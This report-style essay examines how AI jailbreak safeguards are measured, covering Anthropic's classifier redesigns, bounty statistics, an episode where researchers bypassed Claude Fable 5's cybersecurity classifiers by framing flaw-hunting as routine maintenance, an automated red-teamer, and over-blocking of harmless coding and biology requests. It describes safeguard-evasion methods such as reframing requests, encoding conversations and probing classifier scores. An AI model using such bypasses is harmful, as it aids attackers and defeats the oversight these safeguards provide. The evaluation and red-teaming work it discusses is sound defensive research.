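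Two other changes could have lowered the rate without making the system safer. Anthropic reduced the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, so testers had less reason to report one that answered six or seven, even though it would count as a high-risk vulnerability. Access also stopped using up testers' credits, so they may have sent more queries that led nowhere, which would lower the number of discoveries per query. Cunningham and colleagues excluded accounts with few blocked queries, which removes people who used the access for other work but not testers who tried many weak ideas.

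Bounty participants failed to find universal jailbreaks for the cascade version, but experts outside the bounty later found some. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that its automated testing had produced a universal jailbreak against Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic confirmed that this jailbreak would have met the standard of its bounty.

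AISI doesn't name the version it tested, so the finding doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's results for the final system. AISI recommends that developers also monitor for suspicious patterns across many exchanges. An exchange classifier can't detect such patterns if it judges each exchange separately, just as the old output classifier couldn't detect harm that depended on the question.

### Did refusals fall by 87%?

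Anthropic says the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than the first version's. The calculation is correct if the earlier figure is 0.38%, but 0.38% and 0.05% measure different things.

| | First version | Final system |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| What it measures | Increase over the unguarded model's refusals | All queries that the classifiers would refuse |
| Sample | 5,000 conversations | One month of live traffic |
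| Guarded model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

In a sample of 5,000, an increase of 0.38 percentage points is 19 conversations. Anthropic reported at the time that this increase was not statistically significant, so the true value could have been much smaller or zero. The sample was also too small to measure a rate as low as the new one, 0.05%, which would be only two or three conversations.

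The two figures also use different units. A conversation can contain many queries, each of which might trigger a refusal, so a rate per conversation will tend to be higher than a rate per query. But the new figure includes queries that Claude might have refused without any classifier, which the old one excluded.

The topics the rules cover matter even more. The 0.38% came from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the same improved methods with their broader rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the classifiers had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. A rate of 0.05% would be 97% lower than that.

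Cunningham and colleagues report a better comparison. They ran the old design with separate classifiers on live traffic, and it refused 0.073% of queries. The final system's rate of 0.050% is about 32% lower, or 230 fewer refusals per million queries. That is still a real improvement, but far less than 87%.

Even this comparison is imperfect. Cunningham and colleagues describe the refusal rates in their comparison of the four systems as coming from the first week after deployment, but the final system's 0.05% comes from a month-long trial in which it blocked nothing. People may also have asked about different subjects in different periods. With this much live traffic, such differences probably matter more than sampling error.

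The refusal rate also rose from 0.036% for the cascade to 0.050% for the final system, an extra 140 refusals per million queries. Anthropic accepted this increase because the final system was much cheaper to run and, if the small number of discoveries is a reliable guide, offered better protection. The exchange classifier and the cascade are therefore better examples of redesigns that reduced refusals.

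The claim about cost is better supported. Anthropic compares an overhead of 23.7% for the first version with about 1% for the new one, though these figures also come from different pairs of models. Sharma and colleagues calculated the 23.7% from Anthropic's prices for Claude 3.5 Haiku, on which the classifiers were based, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they guarded. The 1% is an estimate for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. A classifier of a given size adds a smaller percentage when the model it guards is more expensive to run. But in the direct comparison, the final system used 3.5% as much computing power as the old design, a roughly 29-fold reduction, which is larger than the 24-fold reduction the overhead figures imply.

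The paper has since passed peer review, and Cunningham and colleagues presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Outsiders still can't repeat the main measurements because the classifiers, the successful attacks and the live traffic are private.

### Who prompted the changes

In January 2026, Anthropic wrote only that it had found the two classes of weakness after "additional adversarial testing". Four months earlier, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) was more specific. It describes tests that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran on several versions of Anthropic's classifiers.

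These government testers found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations to evade Anthropic's usual detection methods. Anthropic says the discovery led it to "fundamentally restructure" its safeguards instead of patching that one attack. It made more limited changes in response to the testers' other findings, such as patching a vulnerability to false claims in prompts and improving its detection of disguised text.

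Anthropic doesn't name the new structure in that account, and Cunningham and colleagues don't credit the exchange classifier to a particular report. They thank AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for testing various versions, and HackerOne for supporting the bounty. Still, the government testers' jailbreak closely matches the weakness the exchange classifier addresses, and the timing fits. The evidence of outside influence is stronger here than it is for Robust Intelligence's report and the new tokenizer in Prompt Guard 2, because Anthropic itself connects an outside finding with a redesign.

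Before the government testers exposed the problem, successful participants in the 2025 demo had disguised answers in similar ways, and Anthropic promised to use their results in later versions. The first input classifier already had some training against such disguises, so outside reports may have shown Anthropic that its existing defence was inadequate rather than revealing an entirely unknown weakness.

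The government testers had much deeper access than bounty participants. Anthropic gave them prototypes before release, models without safeguards, details of the system's design and the classifiers' scores as they worked. During critical periods, they and Anthropic were in contact daily. AISI confirms in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it received non-public tools and information about the safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, an AISI tester describes the work as finding and reporting attacks, then helping Anthropic fix the flaws they exploited.

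That access, especially to the scores, probably helped the testers find a weakness in the design. But they were also experts who worked with Anthropic over a long period, so their success can't be attributed to access alone.

The need to save compute explains the other main changes more directly. Cunningham and colleagues introduced the cascade to reduce the compute needed to use the exchange classifier. OpenAI already had a similar arrangement, but its fast classifier flags sensitive topics, while Anthropic's first stage flags signs of a jailbreak.

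The probe came from Anthropic's own research on classifiers that use less computation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found that probes could perform as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model, with almost no extra computation. They also found that probes worked well as a first stage.

| Change | Main reason | Part played by outside testers |
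|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier | Harm that separate classifiers missed | Probably prompted by government testers, with earlier signs in the public demo |
| Two-stage cascade | Cost of the exchange classifier | They tested the result |
| Probe | Cost of the first stage | Their attacks helped Anthropic evaluate it |
| Combined score | Better detection in Anthropic's experiments | Their attacks helped Anthropic choose the design |

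Even the changes Anthropic made to save money depended partly on outside testers. Cunningham and colleagues compared designs using 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers. They excluded testers whose exchanges had gone into training, which implies that they had also trained on attacks from other testers.

Experience with earlier testers changed the bounty too. Cunningham and colleagues found that people submitted better reports when they had sample questions with rubrics, because they could see what kind of answer Anthropic considered dangerous. The rubrics also made the reports easier for Anthropic's staff to evaluate.

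## An outside report that took a model offline: Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5. About a day after hearing of the finding, US officials imposed export controls, and Anthropic shut the model down worldwide. When government testers had broken Anthropic's earlier classifiers, they told the company, and it decided how to respond.

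### From launch to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5 has safeguards that switch users to Claude Opus 4.8 when triggered. Anthropic tuned these so that they also caught some harmless requests, and reported at launch that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

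ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, and that outside red-teaming organisations had found none either. The US government also helped test the safeguards. Dawn's reprint of a Reuters report, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, cites a person close to Anthropic as saying the government had approved the release.

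Amazon's researchers had a result within two days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a scheduled call with White House officials on another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those of other companies. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

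| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon tells US officials about the bypass |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. in Washington | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to act |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are offline |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
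| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The order required Anthropic to get a government licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. US export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

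News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report, says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. The jailbreak was probably not the only reason. Relations had already worsened over Anthropic's growing list of Mythos users, which included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The severity of the government's response is therefore a poor measure of how serious the jailbreak was.

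### How serious was the finding?

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the critic of bounty confidentiality terms who runs Luta Security. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read the report. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused a direct request to look for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the work as ordinary maintenance. They then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

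Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the suspension, described the flaws as minor and previously known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. By 30 June, Anthropic had tested this further and reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws.

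The later account also says, as the first statement did not, that in one case Fable had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work.

Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable's classifiers should block, so by that standard the classifiers failed. But if Haiku can write the same code, the failure gave an attacker nothing new, and Anthropic's proposed severity scale would rate it at the lowest level. Amazon could therefore be right that it had found a bypass, and Anthropic could also be right that the results in the report were harmless.

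Officials weren't persuaded by the comparison with other models. One told Axios that the administration did not consider those models national security threats because they fell short of the level Mythos set. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would not have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, called the issue serious but easy to resolve.

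Most of the outside experts quoted at the time sided with Anthropic. Moussouris argued that finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter, organised by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asking the government to lift the controls. According to Kahn's June 2026 article, the signers argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so.

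The letter is good evidence of how useful security professionals found such models, but weaker evidence about this jailbreak, because Moussouris says the other signatories hadn't read the report. Her own view is stronger evidence. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she said the company wasn't paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026).

Kahn points out that it is difficult to treat the behaviour as purely defensive, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and an attacker could use the same method to find a program's weaknesses. Security technologist Bruce Schneier was less forgiving than the letter's signatories, writing in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that someone had taken only days to get around a restriction meant to prevent cyberattacks.

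### The jailbreak claim Anthropic rejected

Anthropic accepted that Amazon had bypassed a safeguard and disputed only how much this mattered. It responded differently to Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker who claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable shortly after the launch. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes the evidence as several screenshots and what Pliny said were the model's internal instructions. Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

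Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny had only persuaded the model to keep answering after it had refused in conversation. The classifiers run separately from the model, so overcoming its refusals doesn't disable them. Anthropic also said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable, and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

The claim about the source of the answers is plausible because Fable falls back to Opus 4.8 when a user triggers a classifier. Someone who didn't notice the switch could easily mistake the reply for a successful jailbreak. But Anthropic didn't tell SecurityWeek which model wrote the disputed answers, and outsiders can't check the company's logs.

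Publishing Fable's instructions would prove little either way. Anthropic doesn't count this as a cybersecurity risk and publishes such instructions itself.

Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain dangerous content. This is somewhat reassuring, but a review can find only what its monitoring detects, so it might also miss an attack unusual enough to get past the classifiers.

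### What evidence would settle these disputes

To verify a public claim like Pliny's, an independent reviewer would need the full conversations and Anthropic's records of them. The records should show which model wrote each answer and whether a classifier flagged it. An expert in the subject could then check whether the answers contained more than is easy to find elsewhere. Pliny could give the reviewer the conversations privately, without publishing a working attack.

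The Amazon dispute needs a new experiment because Anthropic showed that weaker models could reproduce the results in the report, but not what the same technique would achieve on harder code. Known flaws are a particularly weak test of this, since a model's training data may have described them.

A better test would start with new flaws that an unguarded Mythos 5 can find and other public models can't, then count how many Fable finds when testers use Amazon's technique. If Fable found two out of 100, Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as minor would look right. If it found 70, the technique would give attackers much of what makes Mythos dangerous, even if every flaw in Amazon's original report was trivial. This test also matches Anthropic's stated aim of blocking Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models miss.

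Someone other than Amazon or Anthropic should run it, since Amazon chose the code in the report and Anthropic chose the models for comparison. Both sides would also have to accept the reviewer in advance. Kahn cites an unnamed source who claimed that Anthropic's use of Moussouris may have made matters worse, because the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat".

### The replacement classifier

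Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier for the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the information in the few remaining answers may be too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

The 99% figure applies to one technique. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it is based on or how much they varied, so the figure is weak evidence of what would happen if someone changed the approach.

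Government testers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department that had imposed the controls, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic's announcement, which includes no test results from CAISI, the testers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If they did think the old safeguards were that strong, the new classifier looks more like a condition for bringing the model back than a fix for a dangerous flaw.

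The fallback also limits the fix, because a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had named among the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. An attacker might therefore get much the same help with the code in Amazon's report from the older model, unless its own safeguards prevent it. The new classifier matters more if the technique could have exposed flaws that only Fable can find.

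The government lifted the controls with conditions. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, who saw Lutnick's letter, report that Anthropic agreed to work with officials on protocols for current and future models and to tell them about malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### More blocked coding requests

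Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. Debugging and repairing simple flaws are both on its list of benign uses that Fable's classifiers aren't supposed to block. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defenders. The extra false positives support the prediction that defenders would be worse off, although Anthropic's 99% figure counts against the claim that no meaningful fix was possible.

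Soon after the model returned, users complained about tighter limits on coding and blocked questions about basic biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The new classifier targets cybersecurity, so the biology complaints probably have another cause. Anthropic addressed those separately on 7 August. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

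Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, brought improvements for programmers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the release as an attempt both to address customers' concerns and to offer a better model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises users of its coding tool, Claude Code, about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards.

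The same announcement describes this as 60% fewer false positives, although interventions also include correct blocks. Part of the reduction comes from a rule change, because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. Previously blocked requests that the new rule allows count towards the 60% even if the classifier is no better at telling attackers from defenders. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the reduction comes from the new rule and how much from better classification.

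It's also unclear how much of the improvement reverses the July change. The 60% figure is relative to "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which probably means those in use after July. But in the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic also reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, before the extra classifier. If that is right, Anthropic has more than reversed the overall increase in false positives, though some kinds of coding request could still be wrongly flagged more often than at launch. The safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

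The new rule allows much of what led to the suspension. In June, the government acted after learning that someone could get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities, and in September Anthropic allowed that use. Fable 5.1 still sends requests to write exploits to an Opus model, so it wouldn't write the demonstration code in Amazon's report. Anthropic doesn't say whether officials reviewed the change.

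### Compared with a bounty

Amazon's report led to a decision under rules that neither the researchers nor Anthropic could have known in advance, whereas in a bounty both sides know the rules before testing begins.

| | Anthropic's bounties | Amazon's report |
|---|---|---|
| Who received it | Anthropic | US officials and Anthropic, though accounts differ on the order |
| Who decided how serious it was | Anthropic's staff | Government officials |
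| Time for a response | Often 1 to 10 days for a classifier change | 90 minutes |
| Immediate result | A payment, a fix or a rejection | Two models offline for everyone |

Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, but the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) says that Amazon went to the Commerce Department before informing Anthropic. Going to the government would seem a reasonable next step for Amazon if Anthropic had already heard and dismissed the finding, but if the Commerce Department heard first, Anthropic had no chance to fix the problem before officials became involved.

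The government shut down the model over a finding that the usual bounty might not have paid for. Anthropic's pre-launch figure of 1,000 hours referred to universal jailbreaks. Amazon's technique worked on a much narrower task, and some programmes exclude results of that kind.

Officials also made the decision without the checks that a dispute over severity might seem to call for. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026). The legal researcher Charlie Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress hadn't designed these powers for AI systems open to the public.

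The deadline left almost no time for a technical fix. Even at the speed of its 2025 retraining test, Anthropic would have needed the full 90 minutes to train and evaluate a new classifier, before deploying it. It might have managed a cruder measure, such as temporarily sending every request about software security to Opus 4.8, but that would have disrupted a lot of ordinary programming. The actual fix and the review took 18 days.

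Testers may now think harder about whom to tell. Someone who depends on a model for work has less reason to report a modest flaw if the report could get the model suspended. Reporting only to the developer doesn't remove that risk, because Anthropic has promised to notify the government about significant jailbreaks. A competitor has more reason to report, since getting a rival's model suspended could be worth far more than any bounty.

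The case could also encourage testers whom developers ignore to report to government officials. Barton-Cooper, who received an automated reply from SpaceXAI, might have got more from calling one. Developers have a strong new reason to take reports seriously from the start.

The evidence of how testers have reacted is so far only anecdotal. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic, while others regretted never getting to use Fable. A better indication would be the number and quality of reports that developers receive from independent testers before and after June 2026, which a developer could publish without revealing any attacks.

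## How to tell whether the next version is better

The number of jailbreak reports may fall because a classifier has become harder to break, but also because testers have left, the reward no longer justifies the work, or the questions have become harder. Anthropic changed its bounty's questions and rewards between tests of successive designs, so its report counts would probably have changed even if the classifier hadn't.

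The number of active testers is also hard to know. Gray Swan's public contests attracted a community of about 15,000 people, judging by participation in its Discord chat channel. Its chief executive told Kahn that the number hasn't fallen but would be shrinking without the company's efforts to keep people engaged. Many members could also remain in the channel after they stop attacking models.

### Half the reports in a quarter of the hours

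Suppose testers send in 40 valid reports about the old version of a classifier and 20 about the new one, but spend far less time on the new one.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports | 40 | 20 |
| Hours of testing | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Reports per 1,000 hours | 10 | 20 |

Reports have halved, yet testers now find a flaw every 50 hours instead of every 100. If R is the number of reports and H the number of hours, the rate has changed by a factor of

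(R₂ / R₁) / (H₂ / H₁) = 0.5 / 0.25 = 2.

If testers filed 40 reports in 4,000 hours on the old version and 20 in 1,000 hours on the new one, the new version looks twice as easy to break, but it may not be. Testers tend to find the easy flaws first, so the old version may also have produced 20 reports in its first 1,000 hours. The developer can check this by comparing the first 1,000 hours of each test. The rate could also have risen because less skilled testers left after the first test. To rule that out, the developer can compare results only from people who tested both versions.

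Chance can also produce a difference between versions. If the two versions were equally easy to break, a result this unfavourable to the new one would occur about 1% of the time. With only 4 reports on the old version and 2 on the new, it would occur about a third of the time. Universal jailbreaks are so rare that most comparisons of them involve numbers this small.

### What a fair comparison requires

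Better evidence comes from attacking both versions under the same conditions. Vidgen and colleagues came close by testing every version of their hate speech classifier on the same entries from the final round. A chatbot's safeguards need a more elaborate test because people can keep changing their attacks.

The developer should test both versions on the same questions with the same grader. The questions in Anthropic's invited bounty varied so much in difficulty that swapping a couple could easily change the result more than retraining does. The developer should also withhold some questions from the people who train the classifier.

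The developer should test both versions at the same time, with each guarding the same language model. Testers learn from experience and their tools improve, so testing the old version in spring and the new one in autumn would put the new one at a disadvantage. The developer can assign testers to a version at random, without telling them which one they have, and swap the groups halfway through.

Equal red-teaming effort is hard to define, because a person might make ten careful attempts in an hour while a program makes thousands. The developer should therefore report the hours, queries and money spent in total and for each successful attack, since two versions that can both be broken may differ a lot in how much effort it takes.

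Testers need enough time to adapt their attacks to the new version. Recent outside tests suggest that attackers who adapt pose the main remaining danger. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes, while fixed disguises almost always failed. An automated search by UK AISI also broke Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Replaying old attacks mainly checks that old weaknesses are still fixed, as in the regression test where Anthropic's block rate rose from 93.1% to 98.3%.

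Finally, the developer should measure false positives by running both versions on the same traffic. Anthropic first claimed an 87% drop in refusals, but the figure fell to about 32% once both designs had run on live traffic. If the two versions judge the same million chats, reviewers can concentrate on the ones where they disagree. Suppose the new version alone blocks 300 harmless chats and the old version alone blocks 500. The new version wrongly blocks 200 fewer chats per million, and a change in what people asked about can't explain the difference. The developer can also adjust the thresholds until both versions block the same number of harmless chats, then compare how many attacks each one stops.

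Anthropic made some similar recommendations for safety tests in November 2026. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company wants developers to measure refusals of harmless requests as well as compliance with harmful ones. A model that refused every question about suicide could score well on a test that only counts refusals, but fail people who need help. Anthropic also recommends testing whole conversations, checking automatic graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty, and recording the set-up so that others can repeat the test.

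### Anthropic's automated red-teamer

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of its safety goals, included a plan to have by January 2027 a new red-teaming method that outperformed the "collective contributions" of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty. On 19 October, Anthropic announced that it had met this goal with an automated system.

Anthropic compared the system with the bounties it ran against its biological-weapons classifiers from 20 April to 11 September. It used the same eight questions and three generations of product classifiers, giving 24 question-classifier pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied in one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

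In its October announcement, Anthropic gave no success rates or costs and mentioned no outside check, but it promised a more detailed post, which came out in mid-November. The Chinese technology site 智东西 summarises that post in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). The system, Anvil, runs many independent copies of Claude that attack in parallel and adjust to the replies they get. Researchers can also give it strategies to start from.

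The additional figures make the 23 wins less surprising. In one of the biology bounties, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks, or about 54 hours per question. They found a highly severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. On the other four, Anvil apparently had little or no human success to beat. Testers had spent about 4,700 hours on Anthropic's prototype, so a larger human effort might well have narrowed the gap.

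The 24 pairs are also not independent, because one good attack on a question may work against all three generations of classifier. The 24 to 48 hours are elapsed time, during which many copies of Claude were working at once. But 智东西 reports that Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average when both sides had sent the same number of requests, so Anvil didn't win simply by making more attempts.

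Anvil may have had better information because it has tools for probing the classifier's scores. Anthropic's previous automated system lacked these tools, and bounty participants usually see only an answer or a block. If Anvil used the tools in the biology test, some of its advantage came from that access.

The result was similar for universal jailbreaks. Participants in the latest bounty had submitted a few candidates, and Anthropic compared the best two with three of Anvil's. Anvil's were more severe on average and in the worst case.

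Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that Anvil is better than a bounty of this size at getting answers to these eight questions. It is much weaker evidence about whether the classifiers have improved. Anvil beat people on all three generations, which could happen whether the latest generation was the hardest to break or the easiest. To rank the classifiers, Anthropic would have to publish how severe the jailbreaks were for each generation, or how much effort they took.

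The results show how misleading a low number of reports can be. Within two days, Anvil could find jailbreaks that gave significant harmful information, although a developer going by the 430-hour bounty alone might have concluded that the classifier was fairly secure on seven of the eight questions.

### What counts as a success

Anthropic also compared Anvil with outside cybersecurity experts on six tasks, in which the guarded model had to carry out an attack in a simulated environment without setting off the classifiers. Each task was paired with four model set-ups, making 24 combinations. The experts tried 22 and reported success in 11. Anthropic checked their records and rejected nine of the 11, because the experts had used a second model with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run attack code. Anvil succeeded in all 24, and its first success in each took between half an hour and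 three and a half hours.

Anthropic's rule makes sense for a test of one model's safeguards, since the second model might have produced most of the dangerous content. But a real attacker can combine models, so the experts' 11 successes may be a better guide to the practical danger, while Anthropic's count of two may be a better guide to how well the classifier works. A developer comparing versions has to choose one definition of success in advance and apply it to both.

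The cybersecurity tests also give an idea of how much the safeguards hinder an attacker even when they eventually fail. Most tasks took Anvil 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on. At most, the safeguards made an attack about 28 times as expensive. These figures are more informative than knowing only that Anvil got through, because an attacker who has to send thousands of messages is easier to notice and ban.

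### Old and new versions side by side

Anthropic did use Anvil to compare successive versions of another classifier. This one protects a model's hidden reasoning, the working that a model writes before its answer and that users aren't supposed to see. 智东西 gives results from fixed attacks, from Anvil and from live traffic:

| Test | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that the classifier missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
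| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to succeed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| The same, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success rate of extraction in live traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| The same, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

Every measure improved, but by very different amounts. The share of fixed attacks that got through fell almost 80-fold, whereas Anvil needed only 3 to 3.4 times as many requests. The two improvements aren't directly comparable, because one is in a success rate and the other is in a number of requests. Still, a reader who saw only the first row would probably expect the new version to resist an adaptive attacker for far longer than it did.

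The live figures are closest to what the developer cares about, but changes in them are the hardest to explain. Anthropic introduced other protections during the same period and says it can't credit the whole decline to Anvil. People may also have changed what they tried. The reliability of the 0% for Fable 5.1 depends on the number of attempts. If the true success rate were almost 6%, 50 attempts would still produce no successes about one time in twenty.

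A comparison like this also needs the false-positive rate of each version, since a lower threshold alone could improve every row of the table.

To speed up such tests, Anthropic built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Evaluations with the library took three hours instead of about a day and ranked the versions in the same order. Three hours is short enough to test every candidate before release. Anthropic will still need full searches from time to time, especially if it also trains new versions on the library's strategies.

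A developer comparing two versions of a classifier should test both with the same attacker. Anvil generally gets past safeguards more often when it runs on a more capable Claude model, and changes to its tools can also make a big difference. With a similar budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anthropic's previous automated system completed 75. A developer that upgraded its attacker between tests could wrongly conclude that the classifier had become worse. After the comparison, the developer should test the new version with the strongest attacker available to see how well that version would do today.

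### Comparisons by outsiders

Everything Anthropic has reported about Anvil comes from its own tests of its own products. Much safety testing across the industry still takes place inside the companies that develop the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

Outsiders have run fair comparisons between companies. For its leaderboard, FAR.AI drew on more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*). The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a ratio of 3.5. The expert-guided attacks included 385 and 231, a ratio of 1.7. Grok was easier to break in both sets, but the size of the gap depended on how the attacks were chosen.

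FAR.AI could run the same attacks on each new version of a model. This would work well for Grok and Gemini, which have plenty of room for improvement. It would be less useful for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both withstood every attack. If Fable's successor also withstood every attack, the result wouldn't show whether it was stronger, weaker or the same. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum, and telling the best safeguards apart would take harder attacks.

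An older ranking from Scale AI, *Adversarial Robustness*, had a similar limitation. It used 1,000 prompts written by people and ranked models by how many of their answers were seriously harmful. A fixed set makes it easy to compare models released months apart, but the prompts stay the same as defences change. The ranking also counted only harmful answers, so a model that refused everything would have come first. Scale AI retired it in January 2025.

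The closest examples of independent tests across versions come from governments. CAISI examined Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the July change, but Anthropic reported only CAISI's praise for both. In earlier work with CAISI and AISI, Anthropic gave the testers models with different levels of protection, including none. By comparing such models, testers can tell whether an attack failed because the classifier stopped it or because the model couldn't have answered anyway.

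Government testers could publish a useful result without revealing any attacks. For example, they could report that the new version took four times as many hours to break as the old one while blocking the same share of harmless chats, and include an estimate of the uncertainty. This would be much more informative to the public than general praise.

### Should automation replace outside testers?

Automation has a clear advantage when a developer already knows what it wants to test. Attackers can spend months on a released model, while the developer may have only hours or days to test it before release. A system like Anvil can run the same search with the same effort on every candidate version, whereas human red-teamers may leave for a contest with better prizes.

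Anvil can also be much more efficient than human experts. In the tests on hidden reasoning, the experts sent about 102,200 requests over more than 27 hours before they found their first substantial leak, while Anvil found one after 435 requests. The first success is partly luck, but Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks by the time it had sent as many requests as the experts. The worst leaks found by Anvil and by the experts were about equally serious, so people could also find severe flaws, but more slowly and on fewer tasks.

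People still found attack strategies that Anvil didn't. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of both sides' attacks from the biology test into 54 kinds of strategy. Both sides used 30 of these, people alone used 18, and Anvil alone used 6. Anvil scored better on 21 of the 30 shared strategies, and the strategies only it used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for those only people used. The counts could change with a different sample or sorting method. But if they are roughly right, a test that relied on Anvil alone would have missed a third of the strategies.

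Many of those 18 strategies were weak and might not have led to much. But someone may improve a weak strategy later, and researchers can give it to Anvil as a starting point. This makes human testers more useful to an automated system, even if they rarely beat it.

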